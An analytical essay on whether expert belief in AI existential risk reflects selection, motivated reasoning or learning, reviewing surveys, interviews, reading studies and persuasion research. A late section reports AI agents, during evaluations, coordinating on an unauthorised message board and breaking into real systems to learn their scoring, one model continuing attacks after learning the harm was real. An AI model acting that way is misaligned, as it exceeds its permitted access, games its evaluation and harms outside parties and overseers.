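De Cruz does not think self-selection is a compelling reason for an individual philosopher to give up a belief. Someone who took up the subject because of a Christian childhood may still reason well about it. This is true, but it is little help to an outsider who is counting how many specialists accept an argument. De Cruz is more worried about what a field made up of similar people will overlook. Its members may be like a person who chooses carefully between three answers to a puzzle, then finds that a page with twenty-seven more was torn out. Most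 philosophers of religion consider Christian theism and scientific naturalism and little else. AI safety could have the same problem if most of its researchers joined because they were worried about one kind of catastrophe.

Far less selection could explain the trends in surveys of AI researchers. In Field's survey, about 31 per cent of the respondents who did not agree that people can always turn off misbehaving AIs knew the term "scalable oversight", compared with about 10 per cent of those who agreed. Selection would explain this gap if people with doubts about switching AIs off were about three times as likely to learn the term. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, if the corrected figures are right, 68 per cent of the more worried researchers had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 62 per cent of the less worried. A slight tendency for worried researchers to think more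 about the subject would explain the whole difference.

### Is AI risk like religion?

Readers of *Is my view contrarian?* disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. One replaced "God" in Muehlhauser's sentence with "UFAI" (unfriendly AI), a superhuman system whose goals are bad for people. This reader argued that nearly all specialists in the long-term effects of AI believed in the danger before they knew the arguments, so Muehlhauser should not dismiss the much larger group of AI researchers who had not specialised in those effects.

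Another reader called this a false analogy. A five-year-old can believe in God because her parents do, but nobody raises children to believe in unfriendly AI, and people need to know some of the arguments even to understand the term. Another commenter replied that people only need to watch *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, because popular culture assumes that intelligent machines will be hostile. Others doubted that such films teach the relevant idea, because their machines tend to hate people and be bad at killing them, whereas specialists worry about a highly competent system that is indifferent to people.

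The films probably do more to make people believe the conclusion than to make them accept the arguments. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may easily imagine a war with machines without knowing why a system with a harmless goal would resist being switched off.

The reader who rejected the analogy was right that people seldom accept the instrumental argument before meeting some version of it, but selection can occur without a childhood belief. A student might read a two-page summary at nineteen, find it convincing and choose a career because of it, while her friend finds it silly and reads no more about it. Ten years later she is an expert and he is not, because of a judgement each made as a novice. If most specialists joined in this way, their acceptance partly reflects how convincing the argument seems to beginners, an influence the expertise test is meant to filter out.

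Selection may do less lasting damage here than in religion, because an opinion that someone formed from a summary last month should be easier to give up than one she has shared with her family since childhood. But this difference may disappear once she has a job, colleagues and a reputation that depend on her opinion.

Selection may also favour a way of thinking, not just a conclusion. One commenter noted that philosophers of religion are unusually likely to believe that the mind is not physical and to accept a theory of time that, in the commenter's view, relativity had refuted. The commenter concluded that these philosophers trust common-sense intuitions too much, and expected their arguments for God to have the same fault. Similarly, people who are comfortable reasoning about distant and unlikely events may be more inclined both to enter AI safety and to accept its arguments. The two sides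 disagree partly about whether that makes them better or worse judges.

### Sceptics, salaries and self-deception

People who find the alignment argument absurd at first sight have little reason to read the replies to their objections. As a result, few of the people who know the literature are sceptics, and many AI researchers who reject the argument did so as novices in the subject, however skilled they are in machine learning. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* makes a similar point about atheism. If religious students avoid philosophy because they see it as hostile, the atheist majority among philosophers is partly due to selection.

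The two distortions can differ in size. In the example of the 10,000 students, after 290 become specialists, 800 of the remaining 9,710 accept the argument, so acceptance outside the speciality falls only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. A small field can become very one-sided without much effect on the large field it recruits from. This partly supports the commenter who wanted to keep listening to ordinary AI researchers, though those researchers may know less about the arguments.

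People who build AI also have reasons to stay unconvinced. Bengio (2026), in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, describes playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. This "motivated reasoning", as he calls it, differs from selection because it changes what people believe instead of who belongs to the group, but it also contributes to δ. It can occur without a salary from an AI company, as it did for Bengio, who wanted to go on doing work he loved.

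Financial incentives may push people towards or away from concern about AI risk. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, in some versions to entrench the power of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these accusations for their own ends, but grants that many well-funded groups are also working to publicise AI risk. People can also now build paid careers working on AI risk. Bengio's letter invites researchers to consider joining efforts such as LawZero, his non-profit organisation for building safe AI, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

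Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, defends the sincerity of a former manager, Evan Hubinger, on the grounds that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models were profitable. Money cannot have caused a view that came before it, so this is a good answer to the charge of financial interest. But it does not address selection, because people who worked on AI risk that early are the most likely to have chosen the field out of worry.

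### When worried staff leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, notes that he gave up his equity by leaving two months before it vested, and quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. His warning is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to raise the company's value. But his resignation also meant that a survey of Anthropic's staff a week later would have included one fewer worried researcher.

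AI companies lost other worried people that autumn. Benton, who thinks humanity may not survive the arrival of superhuman AI, had just left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns. Whatever the reason, OpenAI had lost three people who had worked on AI safety for years. If the letter is right about the fear, some of those who remained might understate their worry when asked.

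Five departures can hardly change the average in companies of this size, and plenty of worried people stayed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon described a resigned atmosphere, in which people who saw a decent chance of disaster kept working because they thought the race would go on without them. So staying is weak evidence that someone is not worried.

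The effect would be much larger if many people acted on Bengio's letter, which he published in October 2026 and which urges employees who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Suppose those companies employ 1,000 researchers, 400 of whom accept the instrumental argument, and independent organisations employ 100, 60 of whom accept it. Half of the 400 then move to the independent organisations:

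| Group | Accept before the move | Accept after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Independent researchers | 60 of 100 (60%) | 260 of 300 (87%) |
| Everyone | 460 of 1,100 (42%) | 460 of 1,100 (42%) |

The gap between the groups grows from 0.8 to 3.0 in log-odds even though nobody changes their mind. A newspaper could use accurate figures to report that people inside the companies were becoming less worried, perhaps because they had seen the technology up close, or that independent experts were becoming more alarmed. Either report would be mistaken about the cause. Researchers can guard against this mistake by grouping people according to where they have ever worked, so that Coxon still counts as someone with experience of building advanced AI.

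### Public changes of mind

Researchers who become worried about AI late in their careers cannot have entered the field because of that worry. Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they began warning about them in 2023. Both also had reason to resist the conclusion, since it cast doubt on the value of their own work. Their testimony is therefore better evidence than that of someone who went into AI safety because they were already worried.

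The reasons Bengio and Hinton changed their minds determine what their shift is evidence for. Bengio already knew his colleagues' arguments and had treated the danger as a remote problem that others would solve in time. ChatGPT convinced him that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, while researchers still did not know how to control it. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Both men changed their forecasts, which accounts for much of their shift, and a new forecast can suddenly make someone worried without changing his opinion of the instrumental argument.

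Another, more recent change in forecast came from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics.

Outsiders also hear about an unrepresentative sample of conversions. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that people had been warning about AI for years with little notice outside their own community. Coxon's resignation looked like another minor event, but it came after a year of startling AI news, and news of it spread around the world. A researcher who reads the literature and quietly stops worrying is unlikely to get similar attention.

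Suppose that in some year 20 researchers become worried and 40 stop worrying. If the public hears about ten people in the first group but only one in the second, it will see far more conversions towards worry than away from it, even though twice as many researchers stopped worrying as started. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* names two famous converts in philosophy of religion, Edward Feser and Antony Flew, who came to believe in God through studying the arguments, but in De Cruz's survey slightly more people had lost their belief than gained it.

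A listener can avoid this problem by choosing a group in advance and counting everyone in it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the prize committee did not choose them for their views on catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio have since become alarmed, and LeCun has not. This mildly supports the case for concern, but the sample is very small and the three have known one another for decades.

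### Separating learning from selection

Researchers could measure selection directly if they recorded people's opinions before they studied the subject. The gap between specialists and a general group then splits into two parts:

gap today = (specialists before study − general group) + (specialists today − the same specialists before study)

The first bracket is selection, and the second is how far experts' views have changed since they began. For philosophers of religion, with all philosophers as the general group, the first is roughly 2.8 in log-odds and the second is −0.04. These figures are rough because they combine two surveys and rely on people's memories of their past beliefs. A university could get a better estimate by asking computing students in their first week, before they choose a speciality, whether they accept the alignment argument and the instrumental argument.

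A study of AI researchers would then have to question the same people again years later. Results for a whole profession can be misleading because its members change. Between the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020, opinion in comparable departments moved towards the view that some knowledge does not depend on experience, while the philosophers who answered both times moved away from it. Much of the difference came from younger philosophers who had not taken part in 2009. The study would also need to keep in touch with people who left the field, since some may have lost interest in an argument because they found a flaw in it.

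Some of the change in the second bracket will come from news about AI rather than from study. Researchers can allow for this by subtracting the change among students who did not take up the subject. This works only if the news affected both groups equally, but people who choose to study AI probably follow the news about it more closely.

Random assignment deals with both problems, because people's beliefs don't affect which group they join and both groups then live through the same events. Researchers can't assign people to twenty-year careers, but they could test the effect of more than a few minutes' reading if a course on AI risk had more suitable applicants than places. The organisers could draw lots, then question the winners and losers five years later. Some losers would study the subject anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller. Everyone in the study would also have been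 interested enough to apply, so the result might not hold for sceptics who would never have considered applying.

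## What happens when people are given the arguments

Several researchers have explained the AI risk arguments to people, or given them something to read, and asked what they thought. Most of these studies are small, but one study asked AI researchers about the alignment argument and the instrumental argument separately, which the large surveys did not do.

### Gates's interviews

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reviews interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Ninety-two of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came through informal recommendations. The researchers' median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students.

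Gates illustrated both arguments with a story about an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The system may notice that its plans fail when people shut it down. If people read only a one-page memo before deciding whether to approve a plan, the system can leave out anything that would make them refuse.

Opinion was split on both arguments, and many interviewees were split within themselves:

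| | Alignment argument | Instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |

At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation, and at least 15 did so with the instrumental argument. The published analysis counts anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives each argument a small majority. If it had counted only people who never said "invalid", at most 39 per cent would have accepted the alignment argument and 44 per cent the instrumental one. The sorting of answers was also fairly rough, since one person did most of it and Gates did not check all of it. Some interviewees may have used "valid" to mean "fair point", which is weaker than calling an argument sound.

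People who rejected the alignment argument most often gave one of these reasons:

- Engineers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- People have alignment problems too, and AI's will be no worse than theirs.
- Developers will test systems and put safeguards in place before releasing them.
- Designers will not choose objectives that cause the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

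The most common objections to the instrumental argument were that designers would not give a system an objective that made it resist shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it.

Only some of these objections are to the reasoning itself. One is that alignment does not have to be perfect, which is close to Thorstad's point about the system that overvalues green tea. Another is the comparison with people, though it works only as long as AI systems have no more power than people do. Most of the others are predictions that somebody will deal with the danger in time. A researcher who predicts this may well agree that the danger would be real if nobody dealt with it, and may have answered "invalid" because of the word "dangerous" rather than the steps before it.

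Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals. About three quarters of interviewees said at some point in the interview that AGI would arrive eventually, and they were more likely than the rest to accept both the alignment argument (a correlation of 0.28) and the instrumental argument (0.27). Gates concludes that expecting AGI is close to a prerequisite for worrying about it.

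### Changes of mind with no recorded direction

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Twenty-four said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. Gates warns that the figure of 41 per cent is too high, because the question came up mainly in later interviews and Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind. If none of the 39 researchers who weren't asked had changed their mind, the figure would be 25 per cent.

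Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Neither question covered which way people's views had changed, or on what subject, so the answers do not show that the arguments persuaded about half of the researchers who heard them. Someone who came away thinking the case for concern was weaker than its reputation could truthfully report a lasting effect. Saying "yes, I changed my mind" had almost no correlation with accepting the alignment argument (0.01) and little with accepting the instrumental argument (0.10). Of the people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 per cent later reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of those who had not.

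Some people's forecasts shifted. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates checked four of the nine, and all four had ruled AGI out before giving an estimate. Apparently these researchers became less sure that AGI was impossible as they talked about it, which is the kind of change Bengio and Hinton later described.

The interviewer also wanted the arguments to persuade people. Around the same time, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates was working on projects meant to appeal to AI researchers outside the alignment community. This is not a criticism of the interviews, which were partly meant to find out how such conversations go. But an hour with a friendly, well-prepared advocate will usually have some effect on a person's opinions. Measuring how much of that effect came from the arguments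 would require a second set of interviews, in which an equally friendly and well-prepared sceptic made the opposite case.

### Acceptance by standing and familiarity

The interviews are unusual in linking opinions of each argument to measures of expertise. One measure is the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index than those who accepted them. Researchers who accepted both arguments also tended to work at more highly ranked universities, with a Spearman correlation of −0.37 among the 67 academics whose opinions and university rank were both available.

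The negative correlation means that people at better-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments. A Spearman correlation compares two orderings, and university league tables rank the best university number 1, so acceptance rose as the rank number fell.

With 67 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.56 to −0.14. That would be fairly good evidence of a real link if this were the only correlation tested, but it is one of roughly 370. The full analysis compared about 30 characteristics of the researchers with 12 measures of their opinions and reactions, and Gates did not correct for the number of comparisons. If none of the links were real, about 18 would still have passed the usual test of significance. One version of the analysis had 17 significant correlations, and another, which sorted people into subfields differently, had 26.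 The p-value for universities was 0.002, and chance alone would produce at least one that small among 370 correlations more often than not.

Even if the link is real, a university's overall reputation is a poor measure of how much its PhD students know about machine learning. The h-index is better, but it grows with the length of a career, and the people who rejected the arguments were perhaps a couple of years younger. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, highly cited researchers were no more worried than others, and those with 20 years in their field were less worried. Its questions were about outcomes instead of arguments, so the results do not strictly conflict, but the larger survey gives little reason to expect the h-index finding to replicate.

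The results for argument familiarity were weaker still, though they agree better with other studies. About 76 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41 per cent of AI alignment. Those who had heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the alignment argument (correlation 0.19, p = 0.07). Gates describes the general tendency as weak but fairly robust. Having heard a term is a very low standard of familiarity, since someone could have seen it only in a headline.

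Differences between subfields were larger but hard to trust, because some depended on how Gates classified people. Among those in deep learning, 55 per cent rejected the alignment argument when Gates went by what people said about their own work, but 35 per cent did when Gates went by their websites and Google Scholar profiles. Researchers in computer vision were among the more sceptical on both classifications, and those working on near-term safety problems such as privacy and robustness were among the least sceptical.

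So in these interviews, researchers with more technical standing and those more familiar with the arguments tended to accept them more, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, and Gates used GPT-3 to illustrate the progress of AI. Only about a third of the researchers who expected AGI thought it might come within 50 years, and those who expected it never to come most often said they could not see it arising from current progress. Someone who gave that reason in 2022 would be judging very different systems today, and might answer differently for reasons unrelated to either argument.

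### Which readings researchers preferred

Later in 2022, Gates tried written material and recorded talks. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), about 28 randomly chosen authors from leading machine learning conferences went through eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows the approximate ranking on each measure, where 1 is the best and ranges mark ties.

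| Author and title | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
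| Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | 6–7 | not given | 4–7 |
| Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

The researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers. In their comments, several asked for empirical evidence and objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Carlsmith's talk, a short version of the six-step argument about power-seeking, came last overall, just below Cotra's essay. Gates and Burns note that both pieces are popular among effective altruists and that they admire the pieces themselves.

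Small gaps in the table mean little. Steinhardt's series averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap of that size would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, but the same people rated everything, so a test that accounted for this might find a clearer difference. Everyone also went through the material in the same order and could see who had written it, either of which could have affected the ratings. Tiredness cannot explain the whole ranking, because Gates's talk came seventh and still did well.

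Expert readers agreed least with Carlsmith's piece, the fullest statement of the argument, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the pieces argue for different things. Steinhardt's posts are mostly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow, with little about catastrophe, so almost anyone in the field could agree with them. Carlsmith argues for a much stronger conclusion, an existential catastrophe, and a reader who accepted five of the six steps might still mark "disagree". One commenter on the results suggested asking how far each piece had shifted readers' views on existential risk, which would have measured persuasiveness more directly.

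Another commenter objected to the project's apparent assumption that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. The commenter thought it would be better to find out why knowledgeable researchers disagreed. This is surely correct for anyone applying the expertise test. If researchers dislike Carlsmith's talk because they have noticed a bad step, a more technical version might make the argument more popular without making it better. Field's later reading test did measure opinions before and after the reading, but it was too small to detect modest changes.

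### Eleven texts and 500 members of the public

The poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) gives some idea of how novices react. It had four rounds and about 570 American participants, 500 of them in the largest round. Each participant read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a probability of catastrophe before and after reading it.

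In the largest round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points from 24 per cent. If 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17, so the texts may have had no overall effect.

Counterarguments had a much stronger effect. When a few of them appeared below the argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Each counterargument was a sentence or two long. The one against the argument from capable systems with bad goals, for example, was that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have goals that are bad for people. One reader of the results suggested printing a reply under each counterargument to see whether opinion would reverse again. If it did, the poll would mostly be measuring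 the effect of which side people read last.

One of the eleven texts was a dummy. It was introduced in the same way as the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was third worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, as hoped, but it was rated third most compelling. People may have rated it as an argument about music, in which case their ratings of the other texts may not have been about extinction either. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate of the risk from 26 per cent to zero.

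AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) sets out the ten real arguments. Their effects on people's estimates were roughly as follows.

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | People made powerful by AI may choose a future that others find terrible; AI may speed up and spread other dangerous technologies; events may move too fast for people to control |
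| In the middle | AI may dominate people as people dominate other animals; capable systems may have goals that conflict with human welfare; people may hand over decisions to more competent systems |
| Raised them least | Developers do not understand how their systems work; very large changes carry large risks; AI may intensify harmful competition; experts think there is a substantial risk |

With eleven texts and 500 people, only about 45 people read each text and perhaps 16 of them changed their answer, so the exact order is mostly noise. The broad pattern may be real, since the top three texts are all about ordinary human affairs going wrong and the next three are about AI systems taking control. The texts closest to the alignment and instrumental arguments are in the middle group. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed also thought misuse was the bigger worry, so novices and experts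 may have similar views on this.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because people who warn about AI use it constantly. But the text gave 5 per cent as an example of a substantial risk, while the median participant's initial estimate was 11 per cent. Someone who starts at 11 and learns that experts say 5 has a good reason to lower their estimate. The result may therefore show that people listened to the experts, and it isn't evidence that they ignored them. A text that quoted Hinton, or one that quoted LeCun, would be a better test.

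The results also depended on how people gave their answers. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. People who chose from ranges gave lower initial estimates.

### One talk, heard by newcomers and experts

These studies do not provide a comparison of novices and experts. Gates's researchers had up to an hour of conversation and could raise objections, while the public read a few lines. The researchers said whether an argument was valid, and the public gave a probability of catastrophe. The studies also took place two years apart, on either side of ChatGPT's release. If the public had accepted the arguments more readily than the researchers did, any of these differences could have been the reason.

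The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 provides a closer comparison, because everyone heard the same thing. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares 89 people's answers before and after the event, grouped by how much they said they already knew about the arguments.

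| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The more people already knew, the less they moved towards Soares's conclusion. Experts would move less than newcomers whether the argument was sound or not, because people should change their minds only when they learn something new, and someone who has read the book learns little from a 13-minute summary of it. The pattern is therefore little evidence that knowledge helps people resist a bad argument. The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it needs no special explanation.

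It is better to compare people's estimates than how far those estimates moved, but the result depends on whether they are compared before or after the talk. Before it, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. An hour later the correlation was −0.25, because the newcomers' estimates had risen above the experts'. The expertise test would therefore have found no trend before the talk and a trend against the argument afterwards, although nothing about the experts' judgement had changed. The novices had just heard a persuasive speaker, and nobody asked them a week later whether they still felt the same.

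The novices who serve as the test's baseline may answer differently once they have heard the argument presented well, which is a general problem for the test. A controlled study would need to give novices and experts the same text and questions in the same month, with some people in each group randomly assigned to read something irrelevant instead. It would also need to include questions about particular steps of the argument and repeat the questions later.

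### Testing and oversight, four years later

Some of the objections Gates heard were predictions, and there is now some evidence about whether they were right. Researchers said in 2022 that developers would test AI systems and catch problems before release, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

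Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own that month. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Several models had gained access to real systems. One uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

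These incidents count against a simple version of the testing objection, which depends on tests being a safe place to discover bad behaviour, because here the tests themselves harmed outsiders. They also count against too much confidence in oversight, since the attack on Hugging Face went on for days and Anthropic had to search old records to establish how many of its models had reached the internet. They fit the third step of the alignment argument, in which a system pursues its score in ways that its designers did not want, as the boat that circled for bonus points did on a smaller scale.

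These cases do not show that the objection is wrong about the danger that matters most. The companies learned of the behaviour, in some cases before releasing the model, and an optimist can say that engineers normally find and fix faults this way. Anthropic's models were also roughly following their instructions. They had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they ran without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

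Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, and one of its findings is less comforting. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 continued attacking, even as it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Cotra, whose earlier essay the researchers had rated poorly in 2022, takes a more pessimistic view of the OpenAI case. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

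These events support the instrumental argument less than they support the alignment argument. Breaking into a website to do well in an exercise is different from resisting people who want to switch you off. A system that breaks rules to raise its score might resist shutdown for the same reason, but that inference is disputed, and these incidents do not establish it. They would be unsurprising if the arguments were sound, and only somewhat more surprising if AI were an ordinary technology with careless operators, so they are probably only modest evidence for the arguments.

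The published interview results do not show whether more accomplished researchers were more or less likely to rely on testing and oversight. If they were less likely to, that would be a small reason to trust the trend with expertise. Gates could also ask the same people the same questions again. 82 of the 86 people Gates emailed in 2022 replied, and asking them now would show who has changed their mind about each argument and, this time, in which direction.

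## Why the same argument can strike novices and experts differently

People at the Harvard event may have judged different arguments even though they all heard the same talk. A newcomer who hears that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead has to work out what this has to do with real AI. A machine learning engineer may start wondering whether any system she has trained resembles that robot, and miss what the speaker says next. If the two then give different answers, it may be because they took in the talk differently, rather than because the engineer found a flaw that the newcomer missed.

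### Explanations that help beginners and hinder experts

Educational psychologists have studied a similar problem in teaching. In 2003 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps beginners is useless or harmful to people who know more. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can handle only a small amount of new information at once. A step-by-step explanation saves a beginner from searching for the answer by trial and error. An expert already knows the answer, so she uses up attention comparing the explanation with her own understanding, especially where the two conflict.

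Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler (2009), in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text*, tested this with a speech from *Othello*. Some readers got the 22 lines as Shakespeare wrote them. Others got the same lines with a modern English explanation under each one. The novices were 20 Australian school students who did not know the play, and the experts were 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics who had recently worked with it. After seven minutes' reading, everyone answered questions. These are the average scores, out of 12, on the questions that required an understanding of the whole speech:

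| Readers | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.40 | 3.40 |
| Experts | 4.91 | 9.55 |

The notes helped the students but almost halved the experts' score. Seven of the 11 experts who had notes said they had checked them against their own reading of the lines, and only one found them helpful. If Oksa and colleagues had used only the annotated text, they might have concluded that expertise in Shakespeare does not help readers understand *Othello*. Researchers who gave everyone a beginner's introduction to AI risk could miss the effect of expertise in the same way.

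The *Othello* result is extreme and comes from groups of 10 or 11 people. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, summarised in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with a lot of support, and people with a lot of knowledge learned about 0.4 more with little support. In the *Othello* experiment, the notes lowered the experts' score by 2.9 standard deviations, about seven times the meta-analysis's effect for people with a lot of knowledge. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, experts usually still do better than novices whatever the teaching method, and "expert" in this research often means someone who knows more about one narrow task.

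All of this research is about learning from instruction. Nobody in the *Othello* experiment had to decide whether a claim was true, so these studies do not test whether the effect extends to persuasion. It plausibly does, and that might be one reason why the researchers whom Gates and Burns surveyed preferred technical readings. But an expert who gets stuck on an analogy may have good reason to. The notes on *Othello* are separate from the speech, whereas an example in a popular account of AI risk is often part of the argument. If no real system has goals in the way the coffee robot does, the engineer has found a problem with both the explanation and the first step of the instrumental argument.

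Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing two versions of the instrumental argument with the same premises, one for beginners and one for specialists, and randomly assigning half of the novices and half of the experts to read each. If experts accepted the argument less often than novices whichever version they read, the style of explanation would probably not be the cause of the difference.

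### Careful readers and strong arguments

The best psychological support for the expertise test comes from research on persuasion. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to think carefully take the "central route", meaning they examine the arguments and change their minds if their thoughts about them are mostly favourable. People who lack the motivation or ability rely more on peripheral cues, such as how attractive or expert the speaker seems, or how many arguments there are.

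Knowledge of a topic helps people examine a message about it. If the model is right, the quality of an argument should affect experts' opinions more than novices', as the expertise test requires. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed through careful thought to last longer, so asking the newcomers at the Harvard event again after a month might show how much of their change of mind was due to the arguments and how much to the speaker.

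In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, students heard arguments for requiring a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some had a reason to care because the exam might affect them. According to Macmillan's *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion*, strong arguments persuaded these students more than weak ones did, and a Princeton professor was no more persuasive than a high school student. The other students responded to the speaker's status but not to the strength of the arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality mattered more to people who had a reason to care about the product, and celebrity endorsement mattered more to people who did not.

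These experiments, though, varied how much people cared, not how much they knew. A student who learns that she may have to take an exam will think harder about it, but she won't know more about exams. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that motivation and ability can each make people's thinking biased as well as thorough, so someone who knows a lot may use that knowledge to defend an existing opinion. They also study attitudes, meaning people's general evaluations of things, which they say cannot be correct in any absolute sense. Whether a system with a goal would resist being switched off is a question of fact, unlike whether a university should have an exam, which depends partly on what people want from a university.

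### How researchers decide which arguments are strong

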